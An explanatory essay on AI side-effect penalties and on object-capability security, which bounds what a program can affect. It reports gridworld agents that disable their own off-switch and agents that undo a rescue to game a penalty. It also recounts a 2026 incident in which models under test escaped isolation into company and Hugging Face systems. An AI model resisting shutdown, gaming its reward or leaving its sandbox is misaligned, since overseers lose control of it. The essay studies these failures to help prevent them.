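Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else changes. There are four possible states, and an agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach all four from the state where both are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

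The penalty rises with the damage, but not in proportion. With a hundred vases, breaking one would still give a penalty of 0.5, because it halves the number of reachable states. Breaking all of them would give a penalty of almost 1, so breaking a hundred times as many vases would only double the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future versions could give more weight to the states people value, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

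Penalising any loss of empowerment would miss some damage. Suppose a dish of sushi is on a conveyor belt that destroys whatever reaches its end, and the agent replaces the dish with a vase. The agent loses access to states with an intact vase but gains access to states with an intact dish, so it may have as many options as before and its empowerment need not fall. Relative reachability still gives a penalty, because gaining access to some states doesn't cancel losing access to others.

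### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, one for each goal. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The agent learns to maximise

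R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its actual task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference.

For example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing. An action that earns a reward of 1 would change these values to 4 and 9. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With λ = 0.67, the agent gets 1 − 0.67 × 7/18, or about 0.74.

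The second goal adds to the penalty even though the action makes that goal easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because, in some cases, somebody would switch the agent off if it did nothing. Preventing this would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

They chose the auxiliary reward functions at random, without using any information about what the designer wanted to protect. They used 30 by default but report that five were enough. They think this works because actions with large effects, such as breaking expensive equipment, tend to change the agent's ability to achieve many goals at once, including the one the designer had in mind.

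### How baselines fail

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties learned the longer route. Agents with a penalty based only on the ability to return to the baseline state pushed the box into the corner. Either push makes that exact state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so both routes carried the maximum penalty.

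Other tests showed that the choice of baseline can cause bad behaviour. One natural baseline is the world's starting state. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a deviation from the starting state even though the customer is responsible. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties learned to take the sushi off the belt. Agents with no penalty usually left it alone.

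The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi there too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise break it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so once the agent has rescued it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, while agents with no penalty nearly always left it safe.

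Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that step alone. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the vase is on the belt in the baseline too, so the breakage isn't penalised.

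The error can be large. In one of their examples, somebody will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch immediately differs little from waiting one step, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would give 250. The remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing after each alternative, and compare the results. This requires a model of the world, and the version of their agent without one disabled the switch.

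Turner and colleagues ran agents in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The agents could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable the off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. Apart from the one with no penalty, the agents in this table used a perfect model to look ahead:

| Penalty and baseline | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
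|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

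They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If so, its failures come from its choice of baseline and from counting only losses, not from measuring reachability.

These experiments show that the failures can happen, but the worlds were tiny and the researchers designed them to expose particular faults. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case that the stepwise baseline does not solve. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. The car is not penalised for spilling coffee inside it, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee anyway. A baseline of following the road would avoid this, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

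### Later work

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with just one random auxiliary reward function.

The choice of baseline is still an open question. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, for much the same reasons. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts the weight of the penalty after each outcome, but the designer still has to name a safe baseline action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses an alternative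 that Kosoy proposed in 2021, an agent that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy meant this as a standard for performance, but using it as a baseline for side effects might help with the winding road, since a human driver would probably not crash.

### The blown fuse

In the earlier version of the commenter's rig, the fuse blows with probability 0.9 if somebody starts the battery-powered SAT solver and 0.01 if nobody does. The solver's empowerment over the fuse is 0 bits, even if it has a sensor on the fuse, because the probability is 0.9 whatever the solver prints. The person who decides whether to start the solver has empowerment of about 0.72 bits over the fuse, if they can see the fuse. The fuse contributes nothing to the solver's plasticity, because the solver never reads the fuse and doesn't need the mains.

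The relative reachability penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose the only other variable is a lamp, also battery-powered, which the solver can switch on and off. There are four states, and once the fuse has blown, the solver can reach only the two in which it is blown. If the baseline is that nobody started the solver and the fuse is intact, the penalty is 0.5. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is 0, because the fuse has already blown by the time the solver does anything. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty depends on whether we record that state before or after the surge.

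The attainable utility penalty is also 0 with the stepwise baseline. If the baseline is instead that nobody started the solver, the penalty depends on the auxiliary goals. A goal of keeping the fuse intact would produce a penalty, but a goal of keeping the lamp on would not, because the lamp has its own battery. Random reward functions over all four states would almost certainly produce a penalty too, but only because somebody had included the fuse in the description of the state.

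## How do the available actions change what an optimiser affects?

An agent on a grid had more empowerment in the open than in a dead end because of the walls around it. The commenter under *Two senses of “optimizer”* anticipated the objection that an optimizer_2 would purposely choose an action that affects its environment, while an optimizer_1 would have no such action. If that were right, we could tell what an optimiser can affect by listing its actions, without looking at surroundings such as walls.

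### The same action in different surroundings

Suppose a program can only print text, and it prints "shutdown now". If the text goes to a screen, some pixels change. If it goes to a command shell (a program that carries out typed commands) running with administrator rights, the computer switches off. If it goes to a technician's phone, the technician might switch the computer off, ask a colleague what the message means, or ignore it.

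We can find the effects of choosing by comparing this string with another, such as "hello". Suppose the computer never switches off by itself, and the technician obeys the message four times in ten. The probabilities that the computer is off ten minutes later are then as follows:

| Where the string goes | After "shutdown now" | After "hello" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
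| **Command shell** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Technician** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The program and its actions are the same in every row, so they can't explain why the differences vary.

The list of available actions limits how many futures an optimiser can choose between. In fixed surroundings, a program that prints once and has two possible outputs can choose between at most two futures, though these may be very different, such as a town with electricity and a town without it. The limit rises quickly if the program can print repeatedly. Computers commonly store a character as eight binary digits, and "shutdown now" has twelve characters including the space. A program that can print only 0 or 1 can therefore spell out the command in 96 steps, as long as something decodes the digits and passes the text to a shell.

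A defender of the objection could reply that we should describe actions by what they achieve, and list "switch off the computer" instead of "print a string". The list would then include effects, but only because each action's description includes the program's surroundings. Disconnecting the shell would remove an action from the list without changing the program. Similarly, Skalse's linear program solver has no action that moves a cart until somebody connects its output to one. So whether an optimizer_1 has such an action depends on what is around it, as the commenter argued. The word "purposely" concerns a different issue, which is how a system chooses among its actions.

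### Actual and possible effects

Even in fixed surroundings, a program usually does only a small part of what it could do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), a paper about controlling what programs can access, gives the example of Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive mouse clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a file. But on the widely used operating systems of the time, it ran with all the powers of the person who started it. It could search that person's email for interesting details and sell them on eBay without breaking any of the system's rules.

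Suppose we are considering three variables: a game's window, its saved-game file and the user's email. If a player plays one round without saving, the game affects only the window. If we allow for anything a player might do, the game can also affect the saved-game file. If we allow for any program that could run in the game's place, some of those programs could affect the email too.

To make this precise, let E(p) be the effect set of program p, with the variables, horizon, baseline and threshold fixed, and let P be the set of programs that could run in the same place. The possible effects are then

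⋃ E(p), for all p in P,

which means everything that is in the effect set of at least one program in P. This list includes all the effects of the program that actually runs, provided that program is in P. It also adds a fifth choice to the four that the observers have already made, because they have to decide which programs to include.

The commenter described everything an optimiser affects "at that moment", which suggests the actual effects. The possible effects are more useful to someone deciding whether to install the game, since the program may not be what its seller claims. But the possible effects depend on the program's position rather than its behaviour, much as empowerment does. A SAT solver and a program that prints the date have the same possible effects if they run in the same place with the same P.

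### Permission and authority

Computer security distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. In Miller and Shapiro's account, permissions determine what a program may do to objects it can access directly. Its authority is the set of effects it may cause, either directly by permission or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs.

They illustrate the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file `/etc/passwd`, where Unix systems list user accounts. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not. But if Alice has permission to talk to Bob and sends Bob copies of the file's text, Bob has authority to read the file. Bob's authority depends on both the permissions and what Alice does with them.

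Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, changes the example from reading to writing. Alice now writes to the file whatever text Bob requests, so Bob has authority to write to it. This version better fits a definition based on effects, because reading a file doesn't change it.

The terms "permission" and "authority" still confuse specialists. In *Permity*, a discussion on a mailing list about this kind of security, Nicol (2026) complained that they are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. He took authority to be what a program can actually do and permission to be what a policy allows, and proposed "permity" as a word for both. Another participant, Alan Karp, replied that permission is the ability to call on another object, while authority is the effects of doing so. If that object starts to behave differently, the caller's authority changes although its permission stays the same. This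 happens to the program that prints "shutdown now" when somebody replaces the screen with a shell.

Karp also gave the example of a file that contains a website's home page. Only the web server and its administrator have permission to read the file, but the server shows the contents to anyone who requests the page. Visitors therefore have authority to read the file without having permission, and somebody who looked only at permissions might wrongly think it a safe place for secrets.

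Miller compared permission and authority to heat and temperature, which people long treated as one concept and so struggled to form a consistent theory. He added that permission never exceeds authority. Another participant, Matt Rice, was thinking of cases where it seems to, such as a green traffic light in front of a raised drawbridge, where a driver is allowed to cross but can't. The disagreement seems to be partly about words. The driver has permission if the word means that a rule allows the crossing, but not if it means a working ability to call on an object, as Karp defined it. Rice preferred the word "ability" for cases where a program can cause an effect that nobody authorised, because "authority" suggests approval.

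In an example that Miller liked, Rob Meijer lends somebody his car. The borrower gains the authority to drive a pregnant wife to hospital, which Meijer intends, and also the authority to drive the car into a canal, which he doesn't intend but has no technical means of withholding. A list of possible effects should include both, so "authority" is the more useful of the two terms here. However, it also covers things the borrower could do with the car but probably won't, such as driving it into a canal.

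### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro show how far authority can differ between programs that produce the same result. A Unix user can copy the contents of one file into another with either of these commands:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first, the shell starts the program `cp` and passes it only the names "foo.txt" and "bar.txt", so `cp` has to find and open the files itself. Because the user might type any names, `cp` must be able to open every file that the user can open. Miller and Shapiro conclude that the least authority `cp` can work with is all of the user's authority over files.

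In the second command, < and > make the shell open the files before it starts `cat`. The shell then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for the open files and work only for that process. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other, and doesn't need the files' names or access to anything else.

The commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy the contents of `foo.txt` into `bar.txt`. An observer whose variables are the contents of the user's files would therefore give both programs the same effect set, which contains only `bar.txt`. If we describe the action as "copy this file to that one", their actions are also the same. But their possible effects would be very different, even if each program had only the authority it needs. Suppose the user can read and change 10,000 files. A malicious replacement for `cp` could alter any of them, whereas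 a malicious replacement for `cat` could only put the wrong text in `bar.txt`.

Ordinary Unix systems do not provide this protection, because they run `cat` with all of the user's authority too. Miller and Shapiro argue that `cat` doesn't need that authority. If a system gave programs access only to what they receive at startup, `cat` could still do its job, and a fault in it could do the user far less harm.

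### Bounds on what a program could affect

In general, nobody can predict everything a collection of programs will do. Miller and Shapiro therefore look for bounds, which are lists that include everything that can happen under the system's rules, and possibly some things that can't. A program can't affect any object missing from such a list, though it may also be unable to affect some objects that are on it.

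The simplest method is to draw an arrow for each permission and follow the arrows. In the kind of system Miller and Shapiro study, a program can gain access to a new object only from a program that already has it. Two groups of programs with no arrows between them therefore stay separate. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a calculator from an untrustworthy manufacturer before wireless. The customer could enter financial data without worrying that it would leak, because no wires came out of the box.

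A tighter bound also takes into account how some of the programs behave. Suppose Bob can send messages to Alice and to a third program, Dave. Alice can read the password file and the payroll, and Dave can read the customer list. Somebody has checked Alice's code and found that it sends out copies of the password file but never of the payroll. Nobody has checked Dave's code, which in fact ignores all messages. Different methods then give different answers about which files Bob could read:

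| Method | Files |
|---|---|
| **Bob's own permissions** | none |
| **All permissions, whatever the programs do** | password file, payroll, customer list |
| **All permissions, with Alice's known behaviour** | password file, customer list |
| **Complete knowledge of every program** | password file |

Miller's thesis writes the last three as EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA, where ⊆ means "is contained in". EA is the authority that Bob will eventually have, BA is the bound that takes some behaviour into account, and TA is the bound from the arrangement of permissions. Calculating EA is intractable because it depends on everything the programs do. TA is easy to calculate, but relying on it would mean rejecting many safe arrangements. Miller recommends BA as a compromise. He calls methods based only on permissions unsafe, since they would miss Bob's access to the password file.

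Knowing how a program behaves matters most when someone wrote it specifically to limit access. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to an object, Carol. Instead of giving him direct access, she can hand him a forwarding program that passes his messages on to Carol, and later tell the program to stop. Miller and Shapiro credit this device, the Caretaker, to Redell in 1974. After Alice stops the program, Bob can still send it messages, so his permissions and available actions haven't changed, but his messages no longer affect Carol.

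Some researchers had claimed that systems of this kind could not withdraw access at all. Miller and Shapiro explain the claim by noting that Bob never had permission to access Carol, so there was no permission to withdraw. A list of all programs with permission to access Carol would therefore omit Bob, even while the forwarding program was working. The bound from the arrangement of permissions instead overstates Bob's access. It still includes Carol after Alice has withdrawn access, because the forwarding program might have given Bob direct access.

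Later work supports taking behaviour into account. In *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (2016), Devriese announced a paper with Birkedal and Piessens that calls the arrangement-only bound "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about such code. In Aldrich's *authority question* (2021), a discussion on the same mailing list, Shapiro wrote that any estimate of authority made without running the program is an approximation. If a chain of access leads to an object, he would assume that the program has authority over it until deeper analysis proves otherwise.

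The difference between a list of actions and a list of effects is especially large for AI agents that use tools, because a single tool, such as a command shell, can run countless different commands. Even a bound on their effects is reliable only if the system enforces the rules that the bound assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on cybersecurity tasks, intending to keep them isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached parts of the company's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed other third-party environments. A list of possible effects that assumed isolation would have omitted Hugging Face.

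### Is authority the same for every observer?

Miller and Shapiro write, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." This claim seems to strongly support the effects proposal. Their "frame of reference" is a boundary between a base system, which sets the rules, and the programs that run on it.

Their example has two programs, Q and Bond, connected by a one-way channel. Q can send a whole number to a small program called the writer, which stores it, and Bond can fetch it from another small program called the reader. If we count the writer and the reader as ordinary programs, Q has permission to send messages to the writer and authority to send numbers to Bond. If we count the whole channel as part of the base system, Q has permission to send numbers to Bond. Changing the frame changes Q's permissions, but Q can send numbers to Bond in either frame.

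Two observers who describe a computer at different levels will disagree about a program's actions, because one description includes the action "send a message to the writer" and the other includes "send a number to Bond". If they list the effects instead, they can agree that Bond receives the number, which is the kind of agreement the commenter hoped for.

But they first have to agree on which program they are discussing. Miller and Shapiro apply their terms to "subjects", and a subject may be a single process or all the processes that a user runs. On a system that gave each process only what it needed, the `cat` process would have authority over two files, while all the user's processes together might have authority over 10,000. Authority therefore depends on where we draw the inner boundary around the optimiser, although it stays the same when we move the boundary between the base system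 and the programs.

Observers can also disagree about which effects a program could cause. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of permission and authority in an object-oriented calculus, a miniature programming language used in proofs. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) lists the four resulting types of each: current, eventual, behavioural and maximal. It describes authority as being able to invoke an object's behaviour without a direct link to it. Taken literally, this would exclude direct access, which Miller and Shapiro include in authority. Permission could then exceed authority, contrary to what Miller wrote in 2026.

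Aldrich and his co-authors found a harder case while working on their own definition. An object holds a file but never reads or changes it, and only passes it to whatever function the object is given. The programming language guarantees that this function won't change the file either, although the function may store the file for other code to use later. Aldrich reports that under the 2016 definitions the object has no authority over the file, because no permitted sequence of calls to the object changes the file. He and his co-authors thought the object did have authority, because code that later changes the file could have obtained it only through the object.

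Miller replied that authority is about what a program can cause, so we have to compare what would happen if its code were different. To do that, we must first decide which code to hold fixed and which to vary. He proposed dividing the code into a platform, which sets the rules; defenders, whose code we know; and attackers, which might run any code the rules allow. If Aldrich's object is a defender, its code is fixed and we can ask only what authority it provides to others. If it is an attacker, it has authority over the file, because whether the file changes depends on which code it runs. The observer has to choose the set of code that the rules allow, which plays the same role as P in the definition of possible effects.

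Miller's answer weakens the claim that authority is invariant, although he did not withdraw it. He said he had borrowed the term "frame of reference" from physics, where observers in different frames can make different statements as long as the statements are consistent. For example, a program we treat as a defender can't provide more authority than it would hold if we treated it as an attacker. He also conceded that having to switch frames so often, even in a simple argument, might count against the whole approach.

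Scott Moore, another participant, wrote that if A can cause something only by interacting with B, then A and B together have the authority to cause it, but A alone does not, because B could always prevent the effect. On this view, Bob alone has no authority to read the password file, since Alice could refuse to send it. Miller and Shapiro hold Alice's helpful behaviour fixed, so they reach the opposite conclusion. The choice between these views matters for the program that prints "shutdown now" to a technician, because by Moore's reasoning the program and the technician switch the computer off together.

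### Effects that authority leaves out

Miller and Shapiro study effects that follow from the rules of a model, and they write in a footnote that "we ignore covert and side channels". A side channel is a physical route of influence that the model leaves out, such as the heat a program generates or the time it takes to run. The calculator with no wires was safe only if nothing except wires could carry information out of the box.

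The model also leaves out what happens outside the computer. A program can affect the outside world only by sending a message to an output device, such as a printer, and Miller and Shapiro don't explain how the device connects to the world. We can follow permissions to find out whether a SAT solver can send its answer to the printer, but not what somebody does after reading the page.

These are reasonable limits for a paper about access control, but they exclude the example the commenter used to test the effects proposal. In the commenter's rig, running any program blows a fuse, even if the program sends no messages and has no permissions. Miller and Shapiro's analysis would give such a program no authority over the fuse, however one divides the base system from the programs.

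## How do programming languages and hardware change what an optimiser affects?

The commenter under *Two senses of "optimizer"* also argued that an action's effects depend on the programming language and the hardware. We can test this by following one small search through the software and hardware that run it.

Another participant in that discussion gave the example of a seller who wants to fill a bag with the goods that will bring in the most money. Suppose the bag holds 9 kg and the seller has three items:

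| Item | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| **Drill** | 6 kg | £50 |
| **Toaster** | 5 kg | £40 |
| **Lamp** | 4 kg | £25 |

There are eight combinations, including the empty bag. The algorithm checks each one, rejects any that weigh more than 9 kg, and stores the best one so far. The drill is too heavy to go with either of the other items, so the answer is the toaster and the lamp, which weigh 9 kg and sell for £65.

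As mathematics, this search turns a list of weights and prices into a selection and affects nothing. To get an answer, somebody has to write the search in a programming language, as a function we'll name `pack`, and run it on a computer.

### Effects in a language's definition

*An Algebraic Theory of Type-and-Effect Systems* (Kammar, 2014) describes computational effects as what a program does besides computing its result, such as displaying an image, responding to a keystroke or printing a document. These effects also include reading and changing memory.

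Many languages give each expression a type, which describes the kind of result it produces, such as a number or a piece of text. A type-and-effect system adds a set of effects that the expression may cause. The notation is

Γ ⊢ M : A ! ε,

which means that if the variables have the types listed in Γ, the expression M produces a result of type A and may cause the effects in the set ε. For a function, the set also becomes part of the function's own type, because the effects happen when somebody calls it. If `pack` only calculates, its set is empty. If it also writes each new best combination to a log file, the set contains "write to file".

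The system works out an expression's set of effects from the sets for its parts. For "if M then N else K", it combines all the effects in the sets for M, N and K, although only one of N and K will run. If `pack` writes to the log only when the list of items is empty, its set includes "write to file" even if no seller ever enters an empty list. The set is therefore an upper bound, like the possible effects of a program.

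Kammar writes about compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions and try to improve them on the way. Suppose a program twice sets x to x + 1. A compiler might save work by calculating x + 1 once and storing the result twice. But if x starts at 0, the original program leaves it at 2 and the new one leaves it at 1. If the program instead twice sets x to y + 1, where y is a different memory location, the change is safe. To tell these cases apart, the compiler must track what each piece of code reads as well as what it writes.

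Reading therefore counts as an effect in this sense, although it need not change anything outside the program. Time and energy don't count, since Kammar treats the old and new programs as equivalent even when the compiler improves things such as running time, memory use or energy consumption.

The mathematics makes this omission explicit. Suppose a program can use one memory cell, which holds 0 or 1, and returns "yes" or "no". What the program means depends on which effects it may have:

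| Permitted effects | What the program's meaning specifies | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | a result | 2 |
| **Read** | a result for each starting value of the cell | 4 |
| **Write** | a result, and either a new value or no change | 6 |
| **Read and write** | a result and a final value for each starting value | 16 |

A program that may only read the cell can't change it, because the program's meaning doesn't include a final value for the cell. No program's meaning includes the temperature of the room either, so by this definition no program can affect the temperature.

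### The same function in two languages

Suppose one language includes a function's effects in its type and lets a programmer require that a function have none. If the programmer required this of `pack`, the compiler would reject a version that writes to a file. In another language, any function may write to any file without its type showing this. A version of `pack` that writes to a file then has the same type as one that doesn't, and to tell which is which, somebody has to read the code of `pack` and of every function it calls.

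A `pack` that only calculates doesn't affect the seller's files in either language. But if any function with the required type could run in its place, deleting the seller's accounts is a possible effect in the second language and not in the first.

A language can also control effects by withholding the means to cause them. *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, by Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, begins with a miniature language that has one capability, `out`, which prints text. A capability is a reference to an object that also lets its holder use that object. Programmers can't write `out` in their own code, so a function can print only if other code passes it `out` or something built from `out`. For example, `upp` is built from `out` and converts text to capitals before printing it. The paper proves that code with access only to `upp` can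 print only capitals.

If programmers could write `out` wherever they liked, the definition of `upp` would be the same, but `upp` would no longer restrict anybody, because any function could print directly. This kind of access is called ambient authority, since every program has it without receiving it from anyone. Ambient authority to print need not make every guarantee impossible. If code still had to receive network access from elsewhere, one could prove limits on how it used the network.

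### Why E qualifies and C++, Java and Smalltalk do not

Miller and Shapiro apply the same idea to larger languages. In their object-capability model, an object can affect others only by sending messages to objects it holds references to. Most object-oriented languages come close to this, but to fit the model they must also prevent programs from forging references, directly accessing another object's private data, or sharing mutable global variables.

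C++ doesn't meet the requirements of the object-capability model because a program can turn a whole number into a pointer, a memory address it can use. In the model, code may work out any number it can, but numbers don't give it access to anything. In C++, a malicious version of `pack` that guessed the right number could overwrite a customer list elsewhere in the same program's memory, even though the seller gave it only weights and prices.

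In Java and Smalltalk, tracing references can miss ways for parts of a program to communicate, because different parts can read and change static variables, which belong to no particular object. A malicious `pack` could leave the seller's prices in such a variable, and another part of the program could collect them and send them to a competitor. Neither part would need a reference to the other.

E, a language designed around object capabilities, fits the model, at least in the subset that Miller and Shapiro use. In this subset, if `pack` receives only a list of numbers, it can influence the rest of the program only through the answer it returns. The honest version returns the toaster and the lamp in all four languages, so here too the choice of language changes the possible effects but not the actual ones.

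The guarantee for E also depends on the loader, which sits below the language and creates new objects from code. Miller and Shapiro require the loader to ensure that this code cannot break their model's rules, either by checking the code or by using hardware protection. If the loader fails, the rules no longer limit what `pack` can affect.

### What a proof about a language covers

Devriese and colleagues extend their result from the miniature language to a core calculus (a small formal version) of JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages. Their calculus leaves out some features, such as exceptions. Their main theorem is, roughly, that if everything a piece of code has access to causes only acceptable effects, the code causes only acceptable effects too.

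The person using the theorem decides what "acceptable" means, but it must include doing nothing, doing one acceptable thing after another, and using whatever the code has access to. These conditions are needed because controlling what untrusted code has access to cannot alone stop it from doing these things.

One example from Devriese and colleagues is a ticket dispenser. A counter starts at 0, and each call to the dispenser returns the current number and adds 2 to the counter. Untrusted code receives the dispenser but not the counter. They prove that if the untrusted code finishes, the counter holds a non-negative even number, whatever else that code does.

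The theorem applies only if the code finishes, because untrusted code could run forever. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that whole numbers can grow without limit. Many computer programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and adding 2 to 2,147,483,646 then commonly gives −2,147,483,648. On such a system, untrusted code could make the counter negative by requesting 1,073,741,824 tickets. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the calculus.

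A small change to the language can also remove the guarantee. Devriese and colleagues imagine adding a command, `deepInspect`, that returns all the references an object or function holds. Untrusted code could use it on the dispenser to obtain the counter and set it to 7, even though the dispenser's own code hasn't changed. The language would still count as safe under earlier definitions based only on how references spread.

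To apply the theorem to a real web page, one would also have to show that the browser follows the rules of the calculus and that the processor runs the browser correctly.

### A and C(A)

A commenter on Skalse's post argued that an algorithm never literally runs. Suppose A is a SAT solver's algorithm. A computer C turns A into instructions, C(A), and turns the formula and its variables into bytes. Only C(A) runs, and it is matter in a particular arrangement. We can say that the computer runs A only as long as what happens in the machine corresponds to the steps of A. The commenter calls this correspondence an isomorphism and says maintaining it is an engineering problem.

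The correspondence can fail while `pack` is running. In binary, the drill's price of 50 is 00110010. If a fault changes the second digit from 0 to 1, the machine holds 114 and returns the drill alone. The algorithm's output for the original prices would still be the toaster and the lamp. The machine still follows the laws of physics, but its behaviour no longer matches the algorithm.

The correspondence can also hold while C(A) does things that aren't part of A, a case that especially concerned the participant. A processor may return the correct selection and also warm the room, so we can't learn what else `pack` affects by checking that it gives the right answer.

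Another participant wanted a short way to say that the quarks in a box implement a program that solves a given problem and do nothing else "interesting", but added that this would not imply the box was safe. Deciding what is interesting involves the same choices as defining an effect set.

Skalse replied that one should examine carefully, in each case, whether the distinction between optimizer_1 and optimizer_2 is "leaky". The first participant answered that it is always leaky to some degree, so the only question is how much. Physics supports the claim that ordinary computing has some effect on its surroundings, but whether this makes every optimizer_1 an optimizer_2 is a separate question.

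### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. For one bit, the heat Q released into the surroundings is

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

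The reason, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), is that a bit that could be 0 or 1 has more entropy, or disorder, than one reset to 0. The total entropy of a closed system can't fall, so resetting the bit must raise the entropy of the surroundings, which it does by releasing heat. The limit is unattainable in practice, but experiments have come close to it. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites tests that used nanomagnets and a single atom. Some physicists have claimed that quantum entanglement allows exceptions to the principle, while others have defended it.

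If `pack` overwrites one 64-bit number for each of the eight combinations, and every overwritten bit counts as erased, the search erases 512 bits and must release at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* puts the energy use of modern computers at a billion times the bound, which would give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules. Warming a gram of water by one degree takes nearly three billion times as much energy as that.

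The minimum heat depends on how a machine carries out the algorithm. A machine that kept all its intermediate results would not erase those 512 bits, so Landauer's bound would require no heat for them until somebody cleared the memory. Two machines can therefore run the same search with different minimum heat. Neither Kammar's effect sets nor the calculus of Devriese and colleagues would show any difference between them.

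### Thompson's evolved circuit

Heat is a by-product of the search, and `pack` would give the same answer without it. But a circuit can depend on other physical details to work, even if they don't appear in its design. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) gives a well-known example.

Thompson used a chip with 4,096 small reconfigurable cells. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. He wanted a circuit in a 10 × 10 corner of the chip to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and a different one for a 10 kHz tone. This was difficult because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone takes a tenth of a millisecond. The circuit had no clock or external timing components.

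A genetic algorithm designed the circuit, starting from 50 random configurations. It scored every configuration by loading it onto the real chip and measuring its output. It then made the next generation by combining and randomly altering configurations, with better ones more likely to contribute. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit showed no visible errors on an oscilloscope.

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced the connections that led to its output. Only about half the cells and wires had any such path. He then fixed the cells' outputs at constant values to see whether the circuit's behaviour changed. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, but these included some with no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although the result it calculated went to no other cell. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced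 their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

If Thompson had relied on tracing connections, he would have left out cells that the circuit needed. Miller and Shapiro's method of following permissions has the same limitation.

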